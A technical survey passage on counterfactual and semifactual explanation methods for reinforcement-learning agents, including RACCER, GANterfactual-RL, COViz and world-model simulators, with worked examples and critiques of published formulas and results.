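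Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, have replaced adversarial networks in much of image generation. *Look Back* (2026) applies one to Chrome Dino, the browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles. The model takes an observed moment and predicts what would have followed a different action. It preserves the chance events that occurred, so the same obstacles appear in both versions. The paper reports good scores on standard criteria for counterfactual images. Unlike the methods of Olson and Huber and their colleagues, however, it does not alter the scene to try to make the agent act differently, and it uses the results to train agents rather than to explain them to people.

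## How can altered states be limited to ones the agent could reach?

A generated scene can look like the game and make the agent choose the target action, yet be impossible to reach through play, like the board in Gajcin's chess example. Another scene can look quite different from the original but be only two moves away. Proximity and sparsity measure how little a scene's features change, so selecting for them favours the unreachable scene.

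Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) add that the world may change while someone is acting on an explanation. For example, by the time a loan applicant meets every condition in an explanation, the bank may have changed its conditions. Their method, RACCER, therefore searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one in which the agent chooses the named action, rather than altering the scene directly. A simulator carries out the actions, so every state along the way is possible under the rules.

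Saulières describes a simpler approach by Druce and colleagues, who define a few changes in advance, such as a different position for the player, and show how the agent would act after each one. Designers can pick legal changes, but they have to think of them themselves, and the viewer does not learn how to get from the original state to the altered one.

### Scoring a sequence of actions

RACCER gives three scores to each sequence of actions A that starts in state x. Each score is between 0 and 1, and lower is better.

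The first is reachability, which is the number of actions, rescaled to fit that range:

$$R(x,A) = \mathrm{len}(A)$$

The second concerns path likelihood, or how probable those actions are under the agent's own policy. Gajcin and Dusparic imagine an agent that has to fetch either a red or a blue key before it can open a door. An explanation might say that it would have gone to the door if it had already picked up the red key. If the agent prefers the blue key, this is misleading, because the agent would hardly ever be in that situation. The score uses the softmax function, which turns the Q-values at each step into probabilities. It multiplies the probabilities of the chosen actions and subtracts the product from 1:

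$$F(x,A) = 1 - \prod_{i} \frac{e^{Q(s_i,a_i)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s_i,b)}}$$

Here a_i is the action taken in state s_i, and b runs over all the actions available there. Because the probabilities are multiplied, long paths are penalized twice, once in R and again in F. A path of five actions, each with a probability of 80%, has a likelihood of only 33%. The score also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the best policy unchanged, but if the Q-values of two actions had differed by 1, the probability of the worse action would fall from 27% to almost zero. In her doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin (2025) describes averaging the step probabilities instead of multiplying them, which would remove the double penalty for length.

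The third score is based on stochastic certainty, the probability that the agent really does choose the named action a′ at the end of the path, whatever chance has done in the meantime:

$$S(x,A,a') = 1 - P\big[\pi(x') = a' \mid x' = A(x)\big]$$

A(x) is the state that results from carrying out the actions. To estimate the probability, the program carries out the sequence several times and counts how often the agent then chooses a′. An earlier version of the paper, Gajcin and Dusparic's *RACCER* (2023), omits the "1 −" from the formula for this estimate, so low scores are bad in the estimate even though they are good in the definition. The 2024 version corrects this. The estimate is still rough with the ten runs used in the experiments, because a sequence that works half the time has about a one-in-three chance of appearing to work at most 30% or at least 70% of the time.

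The overall loss is a weighted sum:

$$L(x,A,a') = w_R R(x,A) + w_F F(x,A) + w_S S(x,A,a')$$

### Growing the tree

With six actions there are 7,776 possible five-action sequences, and each can have several outcomes by chance. RACCER therefore builds a search tree and concentrates on the promising parts. The root is the original state and each branch is an action. In every round, the program follows branches from the root to a state at the end of the tree, tries every action there and adds the resulting states, sampling when an action can have several outcomes. It then computes L for each new state and uses the result to update the values of the branches leading to it.

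On the way down, it chooses an action at each node n with a standard formula called UCT (upper confidence bound applied for trees):

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left\{ V(n,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(n)}{N(n,a)}} \right\}$$

V(n, a) is the average value of the states that action a has led to from n. N(n) is the number of visits to node n, and N(n, a) is the number of times the program chose a there. The first term favours branches with high average values so far, while the second, weighted by the constant C, favours branches the program has tried less often.

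After 300 rounds, a validity filter discards every state in which the agent does not choose a′. The program then shows the remaining state with the lowest L.

Neither published choice of signs for the weights in L works for both the tree search and the last step. UCT picks the highest value, but a good state has a low loss, so the values in the tree should be the negative of L. This may be why Gajcin and Dusparic list all three weights as −1, but with those weights the last step would select the longest, least likely and least certain path. Gajcin lists weights of +1, which corrects the last step but makes UCT favour high losses. The method is clearly meant to favour short, likely and certain paths, but anyone reproducing it should check the signs in the code.

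### A shot at the dragon

In one test environment, the agent has to shoot a dragon on a five-by-five grid. It can move in four directions, chop or shoot. A shot succeeds only if the agent and the dragon are in the same row or column with nothing between them. Trees and walls stand in the middle column, and the agent can chop down either from an adjacent square, although walls are harder to remove. New trees and walls appear at random.

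Suppose the agent is in the second column and the dragon is in the fifth column of the same row, with a tree between them. The agent chops, and someone asks why it didn't shoot. The agent could reach a state in which it would shoot by chopping down the tree or by walking around it (up, right, right, down).

In the version of the game in Gajcin's thesis, a particular square of the middle column has a 25% chance of gaining a tree and a 25% chance of gaining a wall at each step. This example assumes that the agent has just cleared that square and that only one of the two can appear at a time. Under these assumptions, the shot is blocked half the time after chopping, but never after walking around. In this example, the agent has invented probabilities of 0.6 for chopping, 0.2 for going up, and 0.8 for each further step once it starts walking around.

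| Cost | Chop | Walk around |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability (actions out of 5) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 − path likelihood | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 1 − stochastic certainty | 0.5 | 0 |
| Loss with all weights at 1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

RACCER would show the grid with the tree gone. If the weight on certainty were above 2.2, it would show the agent on the far side of the tree instead. The explanation of the same agent therefore depends partly on weights that someone has to set by hand.

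L scores the sequence of actions, not the state it ends in. The same chop can remove the tree or end with the path blocked again. Both outcomes have the same loss, and only the validity filter separates them. The viewer sees the lucky outcome and cannot tell that it depended on chance unless the display also gives the odds.

The state that RACCER shows here is also one the agent was about to reach anyway. The more probable the path, the closer the explanation comes to a forecast of the agent's next few moves. The forecast is useful because the viewer learns from it that the tree was the obstacle. But the viewer learns little about how the agent would behave in situations its policy seldom leads to, and someone looking for faults may care most about those.

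### Comparison with GANterfactual-RL

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, the image-translation method described earlier, on 500 situations in the dragon grid and 400 in Frozen Lake. In Frozen Lake, an agent has to reach a goal, and a move from an icy square may leave it where it was. Each environment had one fully trained agent and another with only a tenth of the training.

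In the table, the number before the stroke is for the fully trained agent and the number after it for the under-trained one. Coverage is the share of questions for which the method produced any answer. Sparsity here is the share of features that changed, so lower is better. (The paper's text describes it as the number left unchanged, but its formula counts the changes.)

| Measure | Dragon grid, GANterfactual-RL | Dragon grid, RACCER | Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake, RACCER |
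|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, % (high is good) | 100 / 100 | 75.4 / 77.6 | 100 / 100 | 80.75 / 43.5 |
| Realism, % (high is good) | 76 / 47 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Validity (high is good) | 0.58 / 0.55 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.46 / 0.2 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Proximity (high is good) | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.96 / 0.97 |
| Sparsity (low is good) | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 0.14 / 0.14 |
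| Reachability cost (low is good) | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.15 / 0.10 |
| 1 − path likelihood (low is good) | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.79 / 0.82 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.6 / 0.76 |
| 1 − stochastic certainty (low is good) | 0.99 / 1.0 | 0.18 / 0.26 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.08 / 0.07 |

RACCER does better than GANterfactual-RL on almost everything except coverage, but part of its lead comes from how the test was designed. Its validity is perfect because a filter removes every failure before validity is measured, and GANterfactual-RL had no such filter. A fairer measure is the share of all questions that received a valid answer. RACCER still leads on this measure, but by a smaller margin than in the validity row. For the fully trained agents, RACCER scores 75% against GANterfactual-RL's 58% in the dragon grid, and 81% against 46% in Frozen Lake. For the under-trained agents, the figures are 78% against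 55% and 44% against 20%.

The last three rows need even more caution. GANterfactual-RL produces a state without a path, so Gajcin and Dusparic built a tree of the agent's possible moves and looked for the state in it. If they couldn't find it, they gave it the worst possible score, 1, on all three measures. A score of 0.98 therefore means that the search found hardly any of the states, not that they were far away. A search that covers only part of the possible moves can miss a reachable state.

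In Frozen Lake, most of the states do seem to have been out of reach. If the generator had moved only the agent, the agent could usually have reached the new state in a few steps. But the generator changed 61% of the features, so it presumably moved things that the agent can't, such as the goal. The realism check would not have caught this, because there it requires only that an agent and a goal be present. Gajcin later repeated the comparison with valid counterfactuals only and used a different search to connect the states. She found a path to fewer than 5% of GANterfactual-RL's states in either grid. Using only valid counterfactuals removes the advantage that came from the filter, although her search went no further than five actions.

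GANterfactual-RL was also at a disadvantage because it was designed for images, while these environments describe a state with a few numbers. Gajcin and Dusparic themselves suggest this is why it did worse even on proximity and sparsity.

RACCER's gaps in coverage are less serious than its counts of unanswered questions suggest, because most of those questions were about actions that a well-trained agent would never take. If the dragon is in the rightmost column, for example, the agent never needs to go left. In the dragon grid, 80 of the 123 unanswered questions were of this kind, which leaves 43 real failures, or 8.6% of all questions. In Frozen Lake, 72 of the 77 were, which leaves 5 real failures out of 400 questions, or 1.25% (both versions of the paper incorrectly give 0.0125%). In the dragon example, telling the viewer that no reachable state makes the agent go left would be an informative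 answer.

Gajcin and Dusparic expected GANterfactual-RL to do worse on the under-trained agents because it learns from examples sorted by the agent's chosen action, and those groups are hard to tell apart when the agent still acts partly at random. The results partly support this, since realism in the dragon grid and validity in Frozen Lake both fell sharply. Gajcin and Dusparic describe RACCER's performance on the two kinds of agent as comparable, but its coverage in Frozen Lake dropped from 81% to 44%, and they don't say how many of the new failures involved actions that the agent would never take. This drop is the result that most needs an explanation, because people who debug agents mostly work with unfinished ones.

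### Replacing the tree

In her thesis, Gajcin criticizes the tree search for being slow, looking only into the future, and returning a single answer that depends on the weights. She replaces it with an evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II, which starts with a set of action sequences, combines and randomly alters them, and keeps the best for the next round. It keeps a sequence if no other sequence beats it on all three scores at once, instead of adding up the scores. One result may be quick to reach and another more certain, and the viewer can see both.

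RACCER has two versions. RACCER-Advance searches forward from the present state. RACCER-Rewind goes back a few steps and looks for other actions, or other chance events, that would have led to a present state in which the agent chooses a′. RACCER-Rewind measures distance from the first action that differs from what happened. Gajcin also accepts changes that no agent could make, such as warmer weather in a farming task, because they can still show what the agent responds to.

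Speed was the more pressing problem. In simulations of motorway driving and tomato growing, the tree search could take an hour to produce one counterfactual, so she left it out of those tests. The evolutionary versions were fast enough, and their driving counterfactuals were only one or two actions away.

The reliability of these paths varies widely. In the driving task, the agent chose the named action at the end of the path about 80% of the time. In the thesis's versions of Frozen Lake and the dragon grid, the rate was 50% to 62% for all three RACCER methods, and on the farm, where the weather intervenes, it was 25% to 28%. A farmer who followed such a path to change the agent's advice would fail about three times in four, so the explanation is a poor guide even though the state it shows is valid.

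Path likelihood was low for every method, with none scoring above 0.32 on the thesis's measure, where 1 is best. Gajcin expected this, because getting an agent into a state where it acts differently often means taking actions that it considers inferior. No search algorithm will remove this conflict between finding a likely path and finding a state that changes the agent's action.

### Even if

The same search can find semifactual explanations, which show that the agent would have done the same even if something had been different. An agent that chops down a tree might also have chopped down a wall, although chopping a wall carries a larger penalty. *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, 2024) gives the example of a farmer who learns that the harvest would have been just as large with less fertiliser. It also cites psychological research in which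 semifactuals made an outcome seem more correct and harder to change. When the agent is wrong, such an explanation may therefore persuade people to accept a bad decision.

Most changes to a scene don't affect the agent, so semifactuals are easy to find and few are worth showing. Gajcin and colleagues' two algorithms, SGRL-Advance and SGRL-Rewind, again use NSGA-II to search forward from the present or from a few steps back. They accept only states in which the agent's action stays the same, and they prefer short and likely paths. Two further measures are meant to pick out the interesting cases:

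$$SU = P\big[\pi(s') = \pi(s)\big] \qquad E = \sum_i P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i)$$

Stochastic uncertainty (SU) is the probability that the action stays the same after the path from s to s′. A low value makes a strong argument because the action could easily have changed but did not. Exceptionality (E) is the sum of the probabilities of the events along the path, so a low value means something surprising happened.

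The results treat low values of SU and E as better, but the search formula minimises 1 − SU and 1 − E, which raises both. If the program followed the formula, it was looking for weak arguments and ordinary events. Gajcin's redefinition of SU removes the mismatch for that measure, but the formula for exceptionality still favours the worse values.

Gajcin and colleagues compared their algorithms with S-GEN, a method for classifiers, on measures where lower scores are better. In the dragon grid, S-GEN's average SU was 0.46, while the new algorithms scored 0.80 and 0.84, so S-GEN's explanations were stronger arguments there. This is what one would expect if the search was pushing in the wrong direction. The new algorithms did better on the other measures. The largest gap was in path likelihood in Frozen Lake, where they scored 0.14 and 0.17 and S-GEN scored 0.97. The gap in distance was small,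 with scores of 0.87 to 0.92 for the new algorithms and 0.95 to 0.99 for S-GEN. As in the RACCER comparison, the older method supplied only states, and the experimenters had to search for the paths afterwards.

The thesis also changes the definition of a semifactual, requiring only that the agent still avoid the action the person asked about. If someone asks why the agent didn't shoot, a state in which it walks away would qualify, even though it chopped in the original state. This answers the "why not?" question more directly, but it no longer shows that the agent would have done the same thing.

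### Four methods on a bike-sharing system

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* tests GANterfactual-RL and the three versions of RACCER on a larger problem, a simulation modelled on New York's bike-sharing scheme. At each step an agent chooses a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to and how many to move. A state has 38 features, including the weather and the number of bikes at each of the five stations. The experiment covers 100 states in which the agent's best and worst actions differed most in value.

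| Measure | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER (tree search) | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, % | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Time per explanation | under 1 millisecond | 191 seconds | 35 seconds | 71 seconds |
| Realism, % | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sparsity (low is good) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

GANterfactual-RL first had to train for about 16 hours, while RACCER needed no training. Even with training included, GANterfactual-RL takes less total time than the tree search after roughly 300 explanations, and less than RACCER-Advance after some 1,500. For an operator who wants to know at once why the agent has just emptied a station, the wait for each explanation matters more than the total time. But nearly one in five of GANterfactual-RL's states broke a rule of the system, for instance by putting more bikes at a station than it can hold. A program could check such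 rules and discard the states that break them, if someone has written all the rules down.

The tree search was slower than its successors but changed far fewer features. The methods scored almost the same on proximity, between 0.56 and 0.57. The evolutionary versions returned only one explanation per state in this comparison, although they were introduced partly because they could offer several.

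The 99% coverage is less impressive than it looks because the experiment did not ask for a particular action. The agent has about 250 possible actions, and any state in which it chose a different one counted as a success, even if it only moved one bike fewer. Finding such a state is much easier than finding one for a named action, and it loses the contrast with a specific alternative that makes "why not?" questions useful. In a thesis that includes a case study of the same system, Gajcin concludes that RACCER struggles when there are many actions.

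RACCER also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state and try different actions from there. The bike-sharing simulation could not do this at first, so the experimenters had to add the function. For a hospital or a real road, there may be no simulator, only records of what happened. Gajcin says RACCER cannot be applied directly in that case, whereas GANterfactual-RL needs only the records.

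## What would the agent do from another state or after another action?

RACCER's explanation is a path that ends in a state where the agent chooses the named action. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent usually wants to see what happens next. A program can show this by moving the agent to another state, or forcing an action it would not have chosen, and then letting it continue with its policy unchanged. The result is a counterfactual trajectory that a person can watch as a video.

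### Leading the agent off its usual route

An agent that always starts in the same room may take nearly the same route to its goal every time. Videos of its training runs, even of its critical states, then show nothing of the other rooms, and a viewer can't tell what the agent would do if it started in one of them. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, therefore lead the agent off its route on purpose:

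1. The program runs the agent in the training environment and pauses at a random point.
2. A second policy, the exploration policy, takes over for a fixed number of steps and carries the agent somewhere it seldom goes.
3. The agent's own policy takes control again and plays on to the end.
4. The program shows a video of what the agent did after the handover.

Frost and colleagues call the state at the handover a counterfactual state, but they don't require the change to be small or the agent to choose any particular action there.

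The aim is to show behaviour like that which the agent will produce once it is in use. If the rules of the environment stay the same, it is enough to match the starting points:

$$p_0^{\text{expl}}(s_0) \approx p_0^{\text{test}}(s_0) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p^{\text{expl}}(\tau) \approx p^{\text{test}}(\tau)$$

The left side of the implication contains the probabilities of each handover state s₀ and of each starting state in the new environment. The right side contains the probabilities of the trajectories τ that follow. The implication holds because the same policy acts under the same rules in both cases. Nobody knows the new starting states in advance, so Frost and colleagues treat all reachable states as equally likely. A user who expects the agent to stay close to its training states could restrict the exploration policy to nearby states.

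Equal coverage works well in a small world. With four rooms of equal size, ten videos with random starting points miss any given room only about 6% of the time. With a hundred such rooms, they would miss a given room about 90% of the time, so the user would need some idea of which rooms matter.

A programmer could place the agent on a random square instead of using the exploration policy, but it is often hard to rule out states that can't occur. Reaching a state through a sequence of actions, as RACCER's search does, avoids impossible states, at least under the rules of the training environment. It also gives a coherent recent past to agents that take in several frames at once, such as Atari agents, although that past includes moves the agent would not have made itself.

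Frost and colleagues consider five ways in which the new environment might differ from the training environment:

| Change | Can the videos help? |
|---|---|
| The agent starts in a different place that it could have walked to | Yes, because the exploration policy can take it there beforehand |
| It starts in a place that it could not have reached | Unlikely, because no video begins there |
| A piece of wall is missing | Yes, if the agent's network represents the new scene much like the old one |
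| The rules of movement change everywhere | Unlikely, because the same start leads to a different trajectory |
| The rules change in a few places | Partly, because the videos can't predict the change but do show how the agent acts wherever it ends up |

They tested only the first of these changes, in a grid of four connected rooms. They programmed the exploration policy, rather than training it, to pick a reachable square at random and walk there. This let them test whether varied starting points help people without also testing how well a program can learn to explore. People who watched the videos did better than those who watched ordinary ones on one of two tasks. It remains unknown whether a learned explorer could cover a larger environment well enough.

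The missing wall is the most doubtful case in the table. The videos help only if the agent treats the altered scene like the original. The surest way to check is to run the agent in the altered scene, which makes the videos unnecessary.

### Small changes that stop an agent

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) had already found that a trained agent can react badly to changes of this size. Their agent played Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player avoids five enemies and earns points for each line segment it covers for the first time. They wrote a version of the game that lets an experimenter change single features before play begins.

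In one run they filled in a single segment in advance, which left the agent at least as close to finishing the level, yet it earned about a tenth of its usual reward. When they filled in one to four segments, or moved the player's starting point, the agent mostly stood still, and the game often ended before the agent had covered any segment. The altered games were not much harder. Agents trained with random starting points earned 90% as much as the normal agent did in the normal game, and agents trained with filled segments earned 77% as much.

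Witty and colleagues distinguish states that the agent reaches by following its own policy, states that only some other policy would reach, and states that no policy could reach in the training environment. Frost and colleagues use an exploration policy to reach states that the agent's own policy would seldom visit. Witty and colleagues produced such states by making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions, or by having it take over a game that a person or a different agent had started. They also put the agent in unreachable states to test whether it had learned a general skill, because only those states are certain not to have appeared in its training.

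Placing the agent by hand also makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. A game begun by a person differs from the agent's own games in many ways at once. If the experimenter changes only the starting point and the agent freezes, the starting point is the cause.

In ordinary play, the errors in the agent's value estimates were small and went about equally in both directions, but in unfamiliar states the agent always overestimated the reward it would earn. This is a reason to distrust the Q-values of actions that an agent never takes, and to run those actions and measure the reward instead.

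### Forcing a different action

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that shows what would happen if an agent took a different action. The agent drives a car on a simulated motorway and can speed up, slow down, move left or right, or do nothing. At each moment of a run, the program makes the car take the agent's second-best action, lets the agent's policy control the car from there, and records the seven states that follow. It then restores the original moment and continues with the action the agent preferred. One video shows both outcomes. The agent's car is green, and a red rectangle that starts around it moves away as the alternative unfolds.

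Amitai and colleagues chose the second-best action because it is the most likely alternative. Their program could also use the worst action or one that the viewer names. With the default, the viewer does not have to ask, but the video may show an alternative that the viewer was not wondering about. The video's length is also a compromise, because a shorter one would end before the two futures separated, and in a longer one later events would influence the outcome more than the action in question did.

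Often the futures hardly separate at all, because the agent corrects the forced action with its next move. This happened when Amitai and colleagues chose scenes by the gap between Q-values, roughly as HIGHLIGHTS does. In the scenes with the largest gaps, the agent had a strong incentive to return to its original path, so the two trajectories came out nearly identical. They therefore rank scenes by how different the two final states are:

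$$I(s_i) = \big|V(s^{p}_{i+k}) - V(s^{q}_{i+k})\big|$$

V is the return the agent expects from a state onwards, k is the length of the trajectory, p marks the future the agent chose, and q marks the alternative.

This score counts only the rewards expected after the two final states, not those collected on the way there. For example, the delivery robot can cross a patch of mud in four steps or go around it in six. After seven steps it has delivered the package by either route, so both values are zero and the scene gets the lowest possible rank, even though only one route crosses the mud. The omission matters less on a motorway, where the car has no destination and keeps driving. The score also depends on the agent's value estimates for states off its usual path, which Witty and colleagues found to be too high.

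Someone who watches two futures can see what each action leads to, but still has to work out which difference mattered to the agent. COViz helped people most when they also saw a chart that split the Q-values by type of reward. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar split to produce an explanation in words. In its example, a person asks why a robot takes the lower route around a wall when the upper one looks shorter. The robot is avoiding stairs near the upper route, which the person couldn't tell from its Q-values alone.

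The program records the trajectory that the agent would follow and a second one in which it first goes up, as the person suggested, and then follows its policy. To compare them, it uses a separate network for each source of reward c, such as the stairs or the goal. These networks, called influence predictors, learn alongside the agent from the same experience:

$$U_c(s_t, a_t) = |r^{c}_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1}, a')$$

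This is the usual rule for learning Q-values, except that it counts only rewards from source c and treats penalties as positive amounts. The program averages each U_c along both trajectories and describes any clear difference in a sentence, for example that going up brings a fear of falling and "going down feels safer". In more complicated environments, it compares only the part of each trajectory from the action in question to five steps later.

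The sentence is about safety, but the number behind it measures how easily the robot could reach the stairs, because the maximum in the formula assumes that the robot heads straight for them. With a penalty of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a square three moves from the stairs scores 0.81 even if the robot would never make those moves. Averaging also gives a long route that passes the stairs once a lower score than a short route that passes equally close, though the danger is the same.

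Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested whether the influence predictors reflect the agent's policy by using them to predict its actions. In a simple grid, the predictions were correct 72% of the time, or 76% with an extra classifier trained to combine the predictors. Accuracy rose above 90% in states where an influence was very strong. The explanations are therefore most reliable near a danger or a goal, and elsewhere they may attribute an action to a source of reward that did not decide it.

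### Whose plan does the agent follow?

After one forced action, the agent usually regains control, which can change the answer. Suppose the delivery robot stands at a junction. The main road to the destination is clean and takes six steps. A lane takes four, but mud covers its second and third squares. As before, each step carries a penalty of 1, and crossing a muddy square adds 3 more. The robot takes the main road, and the customer asks why it did not take the lane.

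| What the robot has to do | What happens | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow its own policy | It takes the main road | 6 | −6 |
| Enter the lane, then follow its own policy | It turns back before the mud and takes the main road | 8 | −8 |
| Follow the lane to the end | It crosses both muddy squares | 4 | −10 |

One square into the lane, the robot turns round because going on would incur a penalty of 9, compared with 7 for going back. A customer who watched a video of this would conclude that the lane makes the package two steps late. If the robot instead stays in the lane, it delivers the package two steps early but gets muddy. This second trajectory explains why the robot does not use the lane, which is what the customer wanted to know. The first shows what happens if something briefly pushes the robot off course.

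The Q-value of entering the lane is −8, because it too assumes that the robot turns back. The customer's plan would lose 4 compared with the main road, not 2. Forcing two actions instead of one is enough to make the robot follow that plan here, since a robot already in the mud does better to go on. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions for this reason, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues' method lets a person specify one.

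Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, look for something between the two extremes. Their agent crosses a grid with a forest, traps and a monster. A person might ask why it goes up and then right, instead of right until it hits a wall and then up. The method turns this plan into a policy of its own by adding a preference for the person's actions to the agent's Q-values:

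$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

Q_t holds the learned values and Q_I the preference. The program learns Q_I in simulation from a bonus for each action a_f that the person named:

$$R_I(s_i, a_f) = \frac{\gamma_f}{\gamma}\; e^{-\left(d(s_i, s_t)/\sigma\right)^2} \big[R(s_i, a_f) - R(s_i, a_t)\big](1+\epsilon)$$

s_t is the state in which the person asked the question, and s_i is a later state in the simulation. a_t is the action the agent had learned to take, γ is its discount factor, and γ_f is the discount factor for the preference. The exponential shrinks the bonus as the distance d from the original state grows, to 37% of its full size at σ and 2% at 2σ, so the agent gradually returns to its own policy. With a small σ, the delivery robot would soon return to its own policy, while a large σ would keep it in the lane.

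The printed formula does not match van der Waa and colleagues' description. The term in brackets is negative whenever the person's action receives less reward than the learned one, so the bonus would discourage the action it should encourage. The two rewards are probably swapped. According to the text, setting γ_f to 0 should hold the agent strictly to the person's actions, but in the formula it removes the bonus.

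Van der Waa and colleagues give two reasons for not forcing the agent to follow the plan. The agent can depart from it briefly if that lets it carry out more of the plan later, and the simulation still uses the agent's own way of choosing actions. This makes sense for a vague plan. But if the customer has a definite route in mind, a robot that is free to improve on it may take a different one, and the simulation then wouldn't answer the customer's question.

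The program then simulates both policies, and classifiers trained for the purpose translate each trajectory into terms that a person understands, such as "next to the forest" or "in a trap". An explanation can list the consequences that occur only under the agent's policy, or those that occur under either policy but not both. Leaving out what the two have in common gives the short, contrastive answer that Miller found missing from most systems. But the first kind of list would not help the customer at the junction, because it would omit the mud, which is a consequence only of the lane.

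The program produces a single trajectory by assuming the most probable result of every action, so it can leave out risks that add up over several moves. If each of five moves had a 10% chance of ending in a trap, the trajectory would show no trap, although the agent would fall into one 41% of the time. Van der Waa and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping all possible outcomes with their probabilities.

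### When the simulator is learned too

All these methods need a way to simulate the alternative. Where no simulator exists, van der Waa and colleagues propose learning one from experience, which is what a world model does. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* pairs its reverse model with a forward model, which can predict what would have followed the person's action. The paper warns that world models in such agents tend to forget how the environment behaves in situations that don't matter to the policy. A counterfactual trajectory leads into those situations, where the model's predictions are likely to be least reliable.

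For robots, the learned simulator is often a video generator. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) uses Google's video model Veo to predict how well robot policies would do with a different background, distracting objects on the table or an unfamiliar object to handle. The predicted success rates correlated strongly with those of real robots, especially for backgrounds and distracting objects. With unfamiliar objects, all the policies did badly, which made them hard to tell apart. The researchers also searched the simulator for unsafe behaviour and reproduced some of it on real robots. These examples show that a generated trajectory can reveal a real fault, but they do not establish how often the simulator shows faults that a real robot would not have.

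A simulator's errors can change what the agent does, because the agent acts on the simulator's predictions. In *PiL-World* (2026), the policy proposes actions, the model predicts what the robot's cameras would then see, and these images become the policy's next input. If an image shows a cup too far to the left, the policy reaches too far to the left, and the next prediction starts from a situation that would not have arisen otherwise. Suppose each predicted step has a 2% chance of an error large enough to change what the agent does, independently of the other steps. A seven-step video would then have a 13% chance of containing such an error, and a fifty-step video a 64% chance. The viewer can't tell whether a strange movement comes from the policy or from the simulator.

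Correct success rates don't rule out such errors. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares generated trajectories with reference runs of the same policies and checks whether the robot fails in the same way and at the same stage. Some models that predicted success and failure comparatively well still got the kind of failure or its timing wrong. The generated trajectories also often understated how much a change to the scene affected success. This is the most damaging result for explanations, because a person who asks whether the robot would have succeeded without the clutter may be told that the clutter made no difference when it did.

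Comparing two actions by generating a video of each can fail even if both videos are believable. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that hidden background conditions must be the same in both. If a car brakes at a green light in one video and accelerates at a red light in the other, the difference in outcomes is not due to the action alone. The remedy is to infer the background conditions from what really happened, change only the action, and predict forward under the same conditions. A hand-written simulator can reuse the same random numbers in both runs, but a video generator that merely produces plausible futures does not guarantee that the background conditions stay the same.

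*Look Back* avoids part of the problem by altering a recorded trajectory instead of generating a new one. A model that does this was easier to learn than an ordinary world model in settings where the effects of the action are easier to predict than the environment's other changes. The advantage should shrink when an action changes nearly everything that follows, because little of the recording remains useful.

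Two further projects try to make the simulated response to an unusual action more accurate. *Rollback* (2026) uses a world model to return to important decisions, try other actions and compare the results. It does this to train robots rather than explain them, and it corrects the model with transitions from the real robot as training continues. In *DreamTrue* (2026), people mark defects in generated videos, such as faults in the robot, in an object or in the contact between them. A reward model learned from their marks then guides further training on counterfactual actions. People can spot a hand that passes through a cup, but they can't tell whether a believable video shows what would really have happened. To find out, someone has to recreate the scene and have the real robot take the action.

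## Which changes to past actions would have changed the outcome?

A viewer who has a particular action in mind can force the agent to take it and watch what follows. If the viewer knows only that the outcome was bad, a program can replay the recorded episode with a few actions changed to find out which ones mattered. When the episode involved chance, the program can either draw new chance events for the replay or keep the original ones, and the answer may depend on that choice.

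### A late delivery

Suppose the delivery robot has two blocks to cross, and on each it can take the street or an alley. The alley always takes 4 minutes. The street takes 2 minutes when it is clear and 10 when a lorry blocks it, which happens on 10% of trips on the first block and 50% on the second. On the recorded trip the robot took the street both times. A lorry blocked the street on the first block but not on the second, so the trip took 12 minutes. The table shows how long the trip would take with at most one action changed.

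| First block, second block | New chance events (average minutes) | Original chance events (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Street, street (as recorded) | 8.8 | 12 |
| Alley, street | 10 | 6 |
| Street, alley | 6.8 | 14 |

With new chance events, the best single change is to take the alley on the second block. With the original chance events, that change would have made the trip longer, while taking the alley on the first block would have saved 6 minutes. New chance events are useful for planning future trips, and the original ones for explaining why this package was late. It is a mistake to compare a replay that uses new chance events with the recorded 12 minutes, because differences in luck alone make even the unchanged actions seem to save 3.2 minutes.

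### Recovering the chance events

In this example the recording shows whether a lorry was there. More often the chance events are hidden, as when a patient gets worse and nobody knows why. Researchers then use a structural causal model, which splits each step into a fixed rule g and a noise variable U that holds everything left to chance:

$$S_{t+1} = g(S_t, A_t, U_t)$$

The program first works out which noise values could have produced the recorded next state. It then changes the action and applies the same rule with those noise values. Sometimes a recording shows little about the noise. For example, if the robot had taken the alley on the second block, the recording wouldn't show whether the street was clear, so the chance of a lorry there would stay at 50%.

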